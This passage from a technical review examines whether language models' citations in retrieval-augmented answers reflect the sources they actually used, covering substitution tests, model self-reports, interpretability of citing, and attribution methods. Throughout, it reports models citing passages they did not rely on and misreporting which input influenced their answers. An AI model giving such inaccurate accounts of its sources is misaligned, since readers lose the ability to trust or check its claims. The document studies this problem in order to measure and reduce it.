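As the last two columns show, all four models above 1.5 billion parameters cited sources for claims made from memory about as often as for their other claims, so a citation didn't indicate whether a claim came from a passage. The two smallest models often left out citations for both kinds of claim.

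A reader who checked the citations for 1977 in the edited passages would find the wrong year and notice the problem. If the passages had not been edited, the same citations would have led to the correct year, and the reader could not have told that the model had relied on memory.

### How the edit changes the result

The choice of false number affects the rates a good deal. The standard edit moved a year by 18 to 40 years. The researchers also tried smaller and larger changes on two of the models:

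| Distance from the true year | Qwen2.5 (7) | Qwen2.5 (14) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

The distance probably matters because a model that had used the original passages fell back on memory once the edited ones looked wrong, as with "Bonn" in the earlier example about Berlin, and an impossible year is easier to notice than a slightly wrong one. The distance would make no difference if the test only revealed which answers had originally come from memory. The researchers accept this and describe the rate as a measure of resistance to contradicting evidence. They think the smallest edits come closest to measuring where answers come from, because there is less often a good reason to reject them.

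The test also makes the opposite error, which could be larger. The 7-billion model could give the correct number without any passages for 220 of its claims. When the passages contradicted it, it followed them in 191 of those cases, and the test counts all 191 as coming from the passages. But in the original run, the passages and the model's memory agreed, so either could have supplied the number, even though the model follows the passages when the two conflict.

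In the first version of the test, the researchers mistakenly replaced numbers in the text of the passages but not in their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029, and a model that read 2016 in the title would seem to be answering from memory. People who checked a sample by hand disagreed with the automatic labels in 18 of 97 cases, and the mistake caused 15 of these disagreements. Correcting it lowered the rate for the 7-billion model from 18.7% to 8.2%, and for Llama from 22.3% to 15.7%.

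In 140 cases, about a quarter of its total, the largest Qwen model gave the false number but also stated the one it remembered and objected that the source seemed to be wrong. For example, it dated the end of the TV series *Jersey Shore* to 2029, as the passages did, but added that the dates looked unusually high and might be an error. The other models almost never did this. The test wasn't designed for such answers, and the researchers count them as coming from the passages. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Such an answer is more useful to a reader than either number alone, because it shows what the source contains and why the reader should doubt it.

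The 7-billion model's rate also depended on the number of worked examples in the prompt, at 5.4% with none and 12.6% with four. The number of retrieved passages made no clear difference. After the titles were fixed, three annotators judged 120 answers from the largest Qwen model, and their majority verdict matched the automatic label in 83% of cases. In most of the others, the answer was automatically labelled as coming from the passages but the annotators attributed it to memory, usually because the model had followed a passage while objecting to it.

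The test works only when the same number appears in both the answer and the passages. This was true of about 70% of the ASQA answers but only 17% of the answers to ELI5, a set of questions that call for long explanations. The rate of memory-based claims on ELI5 was 4.5%, based on only four such claims. It is unknown whether models treat an explanation or an argument the same way as a date.

### Asking the model which document mattered

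Finding out which source a model used would be much easier if the model could identify it. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested whether models can do this on contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Each question came with about nine web documents, some arguing for "yes" and some for "no".

Llama-3.1-70B read all the documents for a question and then named the one that would be "most impactful if removed". Naphade then measured how much removing each document on its own changed the model's probability of answering "yes". The document that caused the largest change counted as the correct choice. The model named it for 26% of 200 questions, compared with about 11% expected from guessing among nine documents.

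There may often have been no document that mattered clearly more than the others. In the same study, adding all the documents changed this model's probability of "yes" by less than one percentage point on average. The differences between single documents were therefore probably tiny in many cases, and noise can change a ranking based on tiny differences. A model that relies mostly on memory can't give a good answer when asked which document mattered most, and the prompt didn't let it answer that none did.

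Removing one document at a time can also miss a document the model used if another document makes the same point. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) raises this problem for long documents with text and images, where the same fact often appears in several places.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, asked a clearer question and included eleven frontier models. In their test, a user suggests an answer to a trivia question, and the model ends its reply with a line stating what it relied on. The researchers also ask the question four times without the suggestion. They count the suggestion as influential if the model adopted it but gave the same answer in at most one of those four runs. They count it as not influential if the model did not adopt it, or if the model gave that answer in at least three of the four runs.

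Nine of the eleven models acknowledged a suggestion that had influenced their answer in only 1% to 31% of cases. The other two acknowledged suggestions more often, but often did so even when the suggestion had not influenced the answer. GPT-5 mini credited the suggestion in 71% of cases where it had influenced the answer and 65% of cases where it hadn't. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 55% and 23%. Zhou and colleagues average each model's accuracy on the two kinds of case, so guessing scores 0.50 and a perfect model scores 1. No frontier model scored above 0.66.

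Models may treat retrieved documents differently from a user's suggestions. When given passages that argued for false answers to science questions, the open model Qwen3-8B tended to credit the passage even when it had made no difference, which is the opposite fault to that of most of the frontier models. A model that over-credits its documents will produce many citations that look fine but don't explain its answers. After Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples labelled by removal, its score on these passages rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84, so models can learn to report influence more accurately, though not reliably.

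A model's report of where its answer came from can be inaccurate and still depend on how it produced the answer. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) asked four open models whether an answer had come from the document or from their own knowledge. A model stores intermediate numbers for each token it reads or writes, and uses them to produce later tokens. The researchers altered these numbers after the model had answered but before they asked about the source. Deleting or replacing the numbers for the document never changed the report. Replacing the numbers for the question and answer with those from a run with the same wording but a different document changed it every time. The report therefore depended on information stored while the model was answering, not on rereading the document.

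It is less clear what that leftover information represents. When the document stated that the capital of France is Paris, the models answered "Paris" and reported that the answer came from the document. When the document was about melting snow, they also answered "Paris" but reported that it came from their own knowledge. By the removal test, then, the document about France made no difference. The models may still have read the answer from it, even though they would otherwise have remembered it. But if the stored numbers reflect only that a relevant document was available, the models' report may be false. Afendulev and colleagues say that their experiments can't separate these possibilities.

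### Why the figures differ

Wallat and colleagues report in their abstract that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. This figure is not the share of unfaithful citations that a user would see, because it comes from inputs in which the researchers had planted the words of the answer in a passage that the model had previously left uncited. Estimating that share would require knowing how often a search returns such passages without any planting. That probably happens fairly often, since searches favour passages that share words with the question, but neither planting study measured it.

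Khan and Bhuyan's rate for the same kind of passage on the same set of questions was 14%, but they used a different model and a stricter method. Wallat and colleagues discarded the answers in which the words did not recur, and without that step their rate would be 39%. Command R+ could also cite any number of passages, and on average it cited three of its five passages for a statement. Adding one more citation is a small change for a model that already cites so many passages, whereas Qwen had to stop citing a passage that supported its sentence.

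Value substitution gave rates of 1.2% to 15.7%, measured over claims that contain a suitable number, whether or not the model cited a source. *Cited but Unused* gives two good reasons why these rates are lower than the 12% to 57% that Wallat and colleagues found. The tests detect different things, and the highest planting rates come from a condition designed to provoke the error. The paper adds that its own rates were between 12% and 22% before it corrected for titles. This explains why the two sets of results once looked similar, but not why they differ now, because an unedited title can't distort a planting test.

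The experiments show that these models sometimes cite passages they did not rely on, and that readers cannot tell from the answer when this has happened. They do not show how many ordinary citations are post-rationalized. The substitution rate cannot be used as an estimate because it rises when a model rejects an edited passage and falls when a model follows one, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

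None of the planting or substitution experiments included a frontier model. The largest model in them was Command R+, which was already old when the paper appeared in 2025. The rise with size among the Qwen models might continue in much larger ones, but the largest Qwen model tested had only 14 billion parameters, which is a weak basis for predicting that. Substitution needs only the text of two answers, so researchers could try it on a commercial model that lets them supply the passages.

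The results would be harder to interpret because frontier models may be more likely to treat an edited source as unreliable. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models report a document's claim when it conflicts with what they otherwise treat as true. With a direct prompt, Claude Sonnet did not report the claim as written in about a third of these cases. When it reasoned step by step first, only 10% of its responses were faithful to the document, and it often treated the document as a parody or a thought experiment.

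## What happens inside a model when it cites?

Comparing answers can show that a document changed the output, but not how the model used it. With an open model, researchers can also record and alter the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Several teams have done this to find out what makes a model add a citation, and what happens when a document conflicts with parametric memory.

### Heads, layers and patching

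Current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token and updates it in a series of layers (Llama-3.1-8B has 32). Each layer adds two things to the list:

$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

Here $x^{l}$ is the list after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is what the attention heads add, and $m^{l}$ is what the feed-forward layer adds. After the last layer, the model turns the list for the latest token into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A token with a higher logit has a higher probability.

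An attention head moves information between tokens. It gives each earlier token a weight and copies more from the tokens with larger weights. If a model takes "Kampala" from a document, attention heads must have moved the information to the position where the model is writing, because no other part of the network moves information between tokens.

A feed-forward layer works on one token at a time. Researchers often treat these layers as the model's store of facts, partly because editing them can change the facts in a model's output. But the layers also process what the heads bring in. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a head that brings together "Golden Gate" and "Bridge", which a feed-forward layer then combines into a representation of the bridge. The division between heads for reading and feed-forward layers for recall is therefore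 only approximate.

Activation patching tests what a component of a model does. Researchers run the model on two inputs that differ in a chosen way, copy the component's output from one run into the other, and measure how much the model's final output changes. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that the results depend on which inputs and measure researchers choose, and that they show a causal contribution under those conditions, not the model's whole algorithm.

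### What makes Llama add a citation

Van Dort and Heuss, in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, used patching to study Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran short factual questions from the PopQA dataset twice each, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." The irrelevant document was a random fact with the same sentence structure. They prompted the model to cite the document if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation.

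After giving the answer, the model can open a bracket for a citation or end the sentence with a full stop. Van Dort and Heuss subtracted the logit of the full stop from the logit of the bracket. Writing $d$ for this difference, the score for copying a component's output between runs is

$$\text{score} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{irrelevant}}}{d_{\text{relevant}} - d_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

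Suppose $d$ is 4 with the relevant document and −4 with the irrelevant one. If patching a component raises $d$ from −4 to −2, the score is 2/8, which means the component restores a quarter of the difference.

No single component turned citations on. Patching one component from the relevant run into the other typically restored 10% to 30% of the difference. Patching in the opposite direction had larger effects, and corrupting one head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite. Van Dort and Heuss compare this to a logical AND, where several conditions must all hold, so breaking one is enough to stop the citation but repairing one isn't enough to produce it.

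The first condition for a citation seems to be that the document and the question mention the same thing. At the start of the network, a feed-forward layer adds information to the representation of "Uganda" in the document, and the model passes this information on to "Uganda" in the question. Although the question has the same words in both runs, replacing the numbers at that one word was enough to restore or break the citation. Those numbers appear to encode that the document mentioned Uganda too. Many attention heads and feed-forward layers between layers 10 and 20 then contribute, and a few later components either make the bracket more likely or make the full stop less likely. The score doesn't separate these two effects.

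The researchers then scaled the outputs of the important components up or down. Multiplying them by 1.2 recovered over 90% of missing citations and barely affected the answers. Multiplying them by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents. On HotpotQA, where a question needs several documents, strengthening the same components raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%. The components therefore matter beyond the original task, although the model still failed to cite exactly the right documents in almost every answer.

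### Is citing separate from answering?

Van Dort and Heuss found that a model's representation of its answer was not among the most decisive factors in its decision to cite a document. That representation should be important if the model cites the document because it took the answer from there. They conclude that a citation can come from a separate process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer.

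Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the components affect citations. They didn't trace how the model produces its answers, so they can't say how many components answering and citing share. They found a cluster of effects at the answer token late in the network. When they strengthened the citation components on HotpotQA, the share of correct answers rose from 55% to 64%, which suggests that those components do more than cite.

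The choice of documents also limits what the experiment can show about shallow cues. The irrelevant document differed from the relevant one in both the country and the answer. Even a model that checked whether a document named Uganda's capital would need to notice whether it was about Uganda, so matching entities could be the first step of a better check. A document such as "Uganda borders Kenya" would be a harder test because it has the right entity but not the answer. If the model cited it for "Kampala", the cue would clearly be too shallow.

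Matching the entity may also help determine whether the answer comes from the document or from the model's parametric memory. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026), when researchers stopped the tokens that name an entity from attending to the retrieved text in the early layers, the models' answers shifted strongly towards parametric memory. For entities named in text, early attention to the document normally suppresses the later feed-forward layers that would recall facts about the entity. If Llama works this way, the connection between the two mentions of Uganda could both encourage a citation and make the model more likely to use the document. Neither study tested the two effects together.

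### Scores for reading and recall

Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, looked for internal signs of a bad citation at the moment when the model writes the source's number. They count a citation as bad if the cited document doesn't support the claim. Their method therefore tries to detect missing support, not post-rationalization. It uses four scores:

- Contextual alignment compares the representation of the citation number with those of the words in the source documents, giving more weight to words that a head attends to. The score is a cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.
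- Attention-sink use is the share of a head's attention that goes to the first token of the input. Heads often attend to this token although it says nothing about the topic, and Dassen and colleagues think this helps the model combine information.
- Parametric force is the size of the feed-forward layer's contribution, $\lVert m^{l} \rVert$.
- Pathway alignment is the cosine similarity between the contributions of attention and the feed-forward layer:

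$$\text{PAS}^{l} = \frac{a^{l} \cdot m^{l}}{\lVert a^{l} \rVert \, \lVert m^{l} \rVert}$$

Two Llama models wrote reports from up to 15 documents, and a larger Llama model judged whether the cited documents supported the claims. Its verdicts agreed fairly well with two people's on a sample of 100 (a mean kappa of 0.68). The 3-billion-parameter model produced 301 citations, 93 of them bad, and the 8-billion-parameter model produced 572, 107 of them bad. The researchers trained simple classifiers to separate good citations from bad ones using the four scores.

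The best AUROC scores were 0.715 for the smaller model and 0.737 for the larger one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. The paper reports an improvement of up to 37.5% over an earlier method, ReDeEP, but ReDeEP scored only 0.536 with the classifier used for that comparison. With another classifier, ReDeEP reached 0.613, and a simple measure of the model's uncertainty reached 0.671 without any classifier. Even the best version of FACTUM was wrong about two of every three citations it flagged in the larger model's reports.

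Dassen and colleagues found that parametric force, the contribution of the feed-forward layers, was larger at correct citations than at bad ones in both models. ReDeEP might lead one to expect the opposite, since it attributed errors in RAG mainly to too much reliance on parametric memory. The researchers suggest that memory helps by confirming what the model has read.

This is a good reason not to treat every sign of recall as a warning, but a large contribution doesn't show what information the layer added. That information could be a recalled fact or the result of combining information from the document, as in the Golden Gate example.

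The result also fits post-rationalization. A model that knows a fact well will probably state it correctly, and a document on the same subject will often support that statement. The citation would then be correct and the parametric force high, even if the model hadn't relied on the document. Dassen and colleagues reply that correct citations also require grounding in the context. But for the 8-billion-parameter model, contextual alignment was higher, lower or no different at correct citations, depending on the classifier.

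They also argue that the two pathways reinforce each other in the smaller model and make different contributions in the larger one. The evidence for this change is weak. In the larger model, pathway alignment was lower at correct citations with only one of the three classifiers used, and higher with the other two, as in the smaller model.

A replication raises further doubts. In *Réévaluation de FACTUM*, presented at a French conference in 2026, Semmar and Sanjuan tested the method on the same two Llama models and on two Ministral models from Mistral.

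| Model (billions of parameters) | AUROC in the original study | AUROC in the replication |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 (3) | 0.715 | 0.571 |
| Llama-3.1 (8) | 0.737 | 0.529 |
| Ministral (3) | Not tested | 0.498 |
| Ministral (8) | Not tested | 0.477 |

Semmar and Sanjuan describe the trends as largely reproducible on Llama, which is generous given how close the scores are to chance. They also report identical baseline scores for three different models, which looks like a copying error, and they had to reconstruct some internal states by hand for the Ministral tests. The low scores may therefore come partly from the implementation, but they still make it hard to rely on FACTUM's internal signature of a correct citation.

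### When a document contradicts memory

Researchers have studied the competition between documents and memory mostly by giving models false statements. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2, a small model from 2019, usually continues with "Google". When the researchers multiplied two heads' attention to the false word by five, the share of true answers rose from 4% to about 50%, because these heads suppress the words they attend to.

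The heads seem to discourage copying in general, whether or not the copied word is true. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they compare the statement with memory and reject it if it is false, by putting true statements in the prompt. Strengthening the same heads made GPT-2 less likely to repeat true statements as well. It gave the right answer less than 90% of the time when the attention was multiplied by five, and less than 70% when it was multiplied by ten.

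This mechanism also doesn't carry over well to newer models. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, the base version of the model in the citation study. Changing its most influential heads raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. They also found that many of the original prompts contained the answer in a product's name, such as "Microsoft Office 2007". Turning the second sentence into a question, without changing any heads, raised GPT-2's share of true answers from 5% to 50% on a somewhat different set of prompts.

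A head's role can also change with the document. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) identified four heads in Gemma-2b whose removal made a false claim more likely when the prompt stated it in one sentence. When a coherent passage argued for the claim, removing two of those heads made the claim less likely. For one head, the effect of removal on the claim's probability went from +0.13 to −0.17. Combining more changes that worked separately could also weaken their effect. With the coherent passages, changing the three best components raised the probability of the true answer from 0.03 to 0.24, but changing ten raised it only to 0.14.

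In the newest replication, *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models without altering any components and found that the choice between document and memory was unstable. Larger models tended to answer from memory more often, which fits the rise with size in the value-substitution tests. But changing only the wording of the question shifted one model's rate of memory-based answers by up to 95 percentage points (the paper's abstract gives 80). Inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false claim and the question raised the share of answers that followed the claim from 29% to 93% in one Pythia model, while the same kind of text lowered that share in some Ministral models.

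*Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024) found that models given retrieved text relied on it heavily and used parametric memory very little. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) finds that memory matters more when something in the conversation prompts the model to use it, for instance if the model has already committed to its own answer. Under these conditions, Llama followed the document 85% of the time for facts it was least certain of and 54% of the time for those it was most certain of.

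A language model may have a simple internal signal for which source it follows. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) instructed models to follow either the document or their own knowledge, and found that changing the representation in a single layer along one direction switched between the two. The same direction worked in other models of the same family. However, an explicit instruction is a much clearer case than ordinary RAG, where nobody tells the model which source to prefer.

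Most real documents agree with what the model learned in training, so a test that depends on conflict between the two may miss ordinary behaviour. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) avoided conflict by giving models passages that left only one source for the answer, either the passage or the model's memory. They removed names that the model could produce from memory and kept names that it couldn't. A classifier using the model's internal representations scored up to 0.96 out of 1 at telling the two kinds of answer apart, compared with about 0.65 for classifiers using only the text.

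The models tested included Llama-3.1-8B, so it seems to contain information about where an answer came from. But this doesn't show that the model uses that information when it cites. And when both the document and the model's memory could supply "Kampala", researchers have no correct label to check the classifier against.

### From a shallow cue to an unfaithful citation

Like the word matching in the planting tests, matching entities can still lead to a faithful citation if Llama took "Kampala" from the document it cites. The cue can lead to an unfaithful citation when the answer came from memory, or when two documents mention Uganda and the model used only one. How often this happens depends on the questions and documents, and patching can't measure it.

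The citation mechanism may also differ between models. Van Dort and Heuss studied one small model with one document at a time, and located its citation components using examples that all had the same sentence structure. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) found that the heads most relevant to tracing answers to the context in Qwen2-1.5B were mainly in the higher layers. Many of Llama's citation components, by contrast, were in the middle layers. Because the two studies used different methods and measured different things, their findings neither conflict nor confirm a common mechanism. The weak results for Llama in the conflict experiments show that results can differ considerably even between models of similar size.

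Patching one component at a time can also miss cases where a component's effect depends on what another component is doing. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) analyses this weakness mathematically. In an idealized network with simple connections, single patches couldn't detect 30% of the dimensions along which the possible mechanisms could differ with two components, and 71.4% with five. The problem isn't always serious in practice. In one well-known circuit in GPT-2, changing an earlier head altered a later head's effect by only 2.6% of its typical size in the median run.

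Such interactions probably matter more for citations, since a process that works like a logical AND is made up of interactions. Patching several components together would directly test whether citation works this way. A test of faithfulness would also have to trace how the model produces the answer. Researchers could block the document's influence on the word "Kampala" while leaving the mark on "Uganda" in place. If the model still wrote "Kampala" and cited the document, they would have produced a post-rationalized citation and could see which components were responsible.

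## Can measured influence replace the model's own citations?

A model that chooses citations by a shallow cue may cite a passage it didn't use. Several research teams therefore ignore the model's own citations and compute how much each source influenced an answer. Most of their methods need the probability of every token in the answer, and *Cited but Unused* notes that closed frontier models don't expose enough of these probabilities.

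### Removing one source at a time

The simplest method is leave-one-out. If the input contains a set of sources $D$ and the answer contains a statement $s$, the leave-one-out score of a source $d$ is the fall in the statement's probability when that source is missing:

$$\text{LOO}(d) = p(s \mid D) - p(s \mid D \setminus \{d\})$$

For this test, the software feeds the model the existing statement instead of having it write a new answer, then multiplies the probabilities the model gives each token. It does this once with all the sources and once more for each source it removes. Researchers often compare logarithms instead, because the probability of a long statement is tiny.

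A statement's probability depends only on the tokens that the model wrote. *Attributing Response to Context* compares the whole distribution over possible next tokens. Its method removes one sentence $c$ at a time and adds up the change at every token of the answer:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_i \text{JSD}\left(P_i,\ P_i^{-c}\right)$$

Here $P_i$ is the distribution for the $i$-th token with the full context, and $P_i^{-c}$ is the distribution without the sentence. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 bit when they have no tokens in common. When a small Qwen model wrote "A mosquito has two wings", the method traced the answer to a sentence that contains "a pair of wings", and the word "two" contributed most to the score.

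The method improved accuracy by about 10.7% on average over earlier ones and was up to three times as fast. Accuracy here means how often the method picks the sentence that the dataset marks as evidence for the correct answer. A match is therefore good evidence that the sentence supports the answer, but it doesn't prove that the model used it.

Both methods have trouble when two sources contain the same fact. For example, two passages might both give the year a small museum opened, and another two might both say that Berlin is the capital of Germany.

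| Passages in the input | Probability of the museum claim | Probability of the Berlin claim |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| A only | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B only | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.94 |

Removing both museum passages lowers the probability of the museum claim by 0.66 and that of the Berlin claim by only 0.02. The model needs one of the two passages for the museum claim, but either is enough. Leave-one-out scores don't show this because they remove only one passage at a time, and every score is 0.96 − 0.95 = 0.01.

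*Attributing Response to Context* recommends reporting that no passage was used when every sentence scores below 0.02 bits. This would be wrong for the museum claim. If the claim depended on one token with a single alternative, removing either passage alone would give a divergence of about 0.0004 bits. One extra run without any passages would distinguish the two claims.

Such duplication is common in real documents. *One Fact, Many Places* describes a report that gives the same figure four times, in two charts and two sentences: the share of voters who saw "more mudslinging" than in past elections. In a sample of questions about long documents, 19.5% required a fact that also appeared outside the location the dataset marked. A language model did most of the labelling, and a check by two people suggested that it had missed some copies.

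The researchers then hid the marked location from four models on questions the models had answered correctly. When the input contained another copy, between 41% and 56% of the answers stayed correct with only the marked location hidden but were no longer correct once every known copy was hidden. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the most recent of the four, 94% of 32 answers stayed correct with only the marked location hidden, and 53% stayed correct with every known copy hidden. The answers that stayed correct in both tests may have come from memory, a copy that nobody had found, or a good guess.

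Hiding every copy shows whether an answer depends on the fact, but not which copy the model used. In the museum example, the four probabilities would be the same even if the model always took the year from passage A when both passages were present.

### Removing sources in combinations

The museum passages can get credit under the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the participants. It averages each source's contribution over every possible order of adding the sources. Passage A raises the probability by 0.65 if it comes first and by 0.01 if it comes second, so its value is 0.33. Passage B gets the same, and together they account for the full 0.66. Each Berlin passage gets 0.01.

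*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds the same contrast among cooperating AI agents. When every agent has an identical clone, leave-one-out scores collapse, whereas a reasonable division of credit should treat the clones equally. Calculating that division exactly can take too much computation, because the number of combinations doubles with each source, from 32 for five passages to about a million for twenty. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) therefore describes the exact calculation as feasible only for small numbers of documents.

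*MaxShapley* (2025) uses less than 6% of the tokens that a full calculation needs, but it does so by scoring how well each source supports the key points of the answer. These scores may be a fair basis for paying publishers, but they measure support rather than influence, so the same answer from another model could get the same scores.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, keep the focus on the model's own probabilities and try only a sample of combinations. Their method has three steps:

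1. Remove a random half or so of the sources (usually sentences) by keeping or dropping each with equal chance.
2. Compute the probability of the original statement with what is left, and repeat, typically 32 times in all.
3. Fit a simple formula that predicts the probability from the list of sources present.

The formula is linear in the logit, which stretches probabilities between 0 and 1 over the whole number line:

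$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_j w_j v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is 1 if source $j$ is present and 0 if it isn't, and the weight $w_j$ is the source's score. The fitting procedure, LASSO, minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty on the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. This suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random removals were enough to find the two sentences out of 98 that mattered.

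Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on two question-answering datasets and one news-summary dataset, using Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini. With 32 removals, it matched or beat leave-one-out, average attention, gradients and text similarity at finding sources whose removal made the statement less likely. Testing removal is better than comparing the scores with human labels because it checks the effect on the model directly. With 32 removals, the method takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer.

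Random removal partly solves the problem of duplicates. Fitting the formula to the four museum probabilities, without the penalty, gives each museum passage a weight of about 2.0, compared with 0.2 for each Berlin passage. But each further copy roughly halves the weights, because a random draw is half as likely to remove all the other copies. With six copies of the museum's opening year, each would get a weight of about 0.1. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their formula to fail in such cases and suggest testing its predictions on a few removals that weren't used to fit it.

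Removal can also change the meaning of the remaining text. If a document reads "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John. Earlier parts of the answer can hide a source's influence. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence follows from the first, so removing the source for the birth year may hardly change the second sentence's probability, even though the source influenced the age.

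### Tracing individual words

*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents MIRAGE, a method that works on single tokens. It first finds the tokens in the answer that depend on the documents, then looks for the words in the documents that influenced those tokens.

For the first step, it compares the next-token distributions with and without all the documents:

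$$m_i = \sum_t P_i^{\text{with}}(t) \log \frac{P_i^{\text{with}}(t)}{P_i^{\text{without}}(t)}$$

The sum runs over every token $t$ in the vocabulary. A token of the answer counts as sensitive to the context if its score is at least one standard deviation above the average. Since this step removes all the documents at once, duplicate passages don't hide their influence on the museum's opening year. But the threshold is relative, so the method can mark a few tokens even in an answer that the documents barely affected.

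For each sensitive token $y$, the second step finds the token $y'$ that the model would have preferred without the documents. It then measures how much a small change to each word of the documents would shift the gap between the two:

$$a_j = \left\lVert \nabla_{e_j} \left( p(y) - p(y') \right) \right\rVert$$

Here $e_j$ is the list of numbers that represents word $j$ in the input, and the gradient $\nabla$ measures the effect of changing it slightly. This kind of score is called saliency. The documents that contain the highest-scoring 5% of words become the citations. Saliency can give a low score to a word the model relied on, because a model that is nearly certain reacts little to small changes.

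MIRAGE agreed with human annotators on 83.4% of short answers in five languages, and on 86.7% after the researchers tuned its threshold on 142 labelled examples. An NLI checker with 11 billion parameters reached 84.2% when given everything in English translation. But the annotators judged whether a document supported the answer. They couldn't see what had influenced the model, so agreement with them shows only that MIRAGE's citations are plausible.

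An NLI checker scored the citations on ELI5, where answers are longer. The F1 score, which combines citation precision and coverage, was 30.6 for Zephyr's own citations and 45.6 for MIRAGE's. For Llama 2, F1 rose only from 26.0 to 27.6 with MIRAGE, and precision fell. Both models have 7 billion parameters and often left out citations when asked to write them.

In one of these answers, the model claimed that entering a code on a keypad prevents false alarms. The retrieved document explains that the code stops the siren after an accidental alarm. The model cited this document and the NLI checker accepted the citation, but MIRAGE gave no source. Qi and colleagues count MIRAGE's result as a success because the document doesn't support the claim. But the model may well have got the code and the keypad from that document and misread it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give this situation as a reason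 to measure influence, since a good method should point to the passage the model misinterpreted. By that standard, MIRAGE may have missed the source.

### Reading citations from attention

Recording what the model attends to as it writes takes less computation. *Reading Citations from Attention* uses a single retrieval head, an attention head that concentrates on relevant parts of a long input. To choose the head, the researchers ran each model on 200 documents and matched each clause of its answers with the most similar source sentence. They scored heads higher for attending to the matching sentence and lower for focusing on one sentence when none matched well.

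The model then answers without any instruction to cite. For each clause $i$, the software adds up the head's attention to each source sentence $j$, scales the totals to sum to 1, and subtracts a measure of how widely the attention is spread:

$$\psi_{ij} = A_{ij} - \frac{H_i}{\log M}$$

$A_{ij}$ is the sentence's share of the attention, $H_i$ is the entropy of the shares, and $M$ is the number of sentences. Suppose there are 100 sentences. If one gets 80% of the attention and the others share the rest equally, its score is about 0.49. If all 100 get equal shares, each scores −0.99, which is below the cutoff of −0.7, so the clause gets no citation.

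The resulting citations had F1 scores between 82.7 and 86.4 on LongBench-Cite, a set of questions about long documents. LongCite-8B, a model trained to cite, scored 72.0 with its own citations and 86.4 with citations taken from its attention. The answers don't change, since the model never has to write a citation.

These support scores, judged by GPT-4o, are impressive. The paper also describes the attention as a trace of the evidence that the model used, but this claim is untested because the researchers didn't remove the cited sentences to see whether the answers changed. They also chose the head because it attends to sentences that resemble the answer, which a judge of support would favor. A head could attend to a matching sentence even if the fact came from the model's memory. In the *ContextCite* experiments, average attention over all heads worked nearly as well as random removal on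 Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. The attention paper's list of limitations doesn't address these problems, because it concerns a method for merging models and seems to belong to another manuscript.

### Training a model on influence

Measured influence can also teach a model to write better citations. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, reward a citation if the cited sentences are both necessary and sufficient for the statement. With $E$ for the cited sentences and $D$ for the full context, the two scores are

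$$\text{necessity} = \log p(s \mid D) - \log p(s \mid D \setminus E)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = \log p(s \mid E) - \log p(s \mid D)$$

Adding them cancels the terms for the full context and leaves the reward:

$$\log p(s \mid E) - \log p(s \mid D \setminus E)$$

The reward works well for the museum claim because it teaches the model to cite both sources. Citing only passage A gives a reward of log 0.95 − log 0.95 = 0, because passage B can replace it. Citing both gives log 0.96 − log 0.30, or about 1.16.

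The reward works less well for the Berlin claim. Citing both passages earns about 0.02 and citing nothing earns about −0.02. The reward therefore slightly favours citing passages for a claim that the model would almost certainly have made without them, and nothing in it specifically discourages this post-rationalization.

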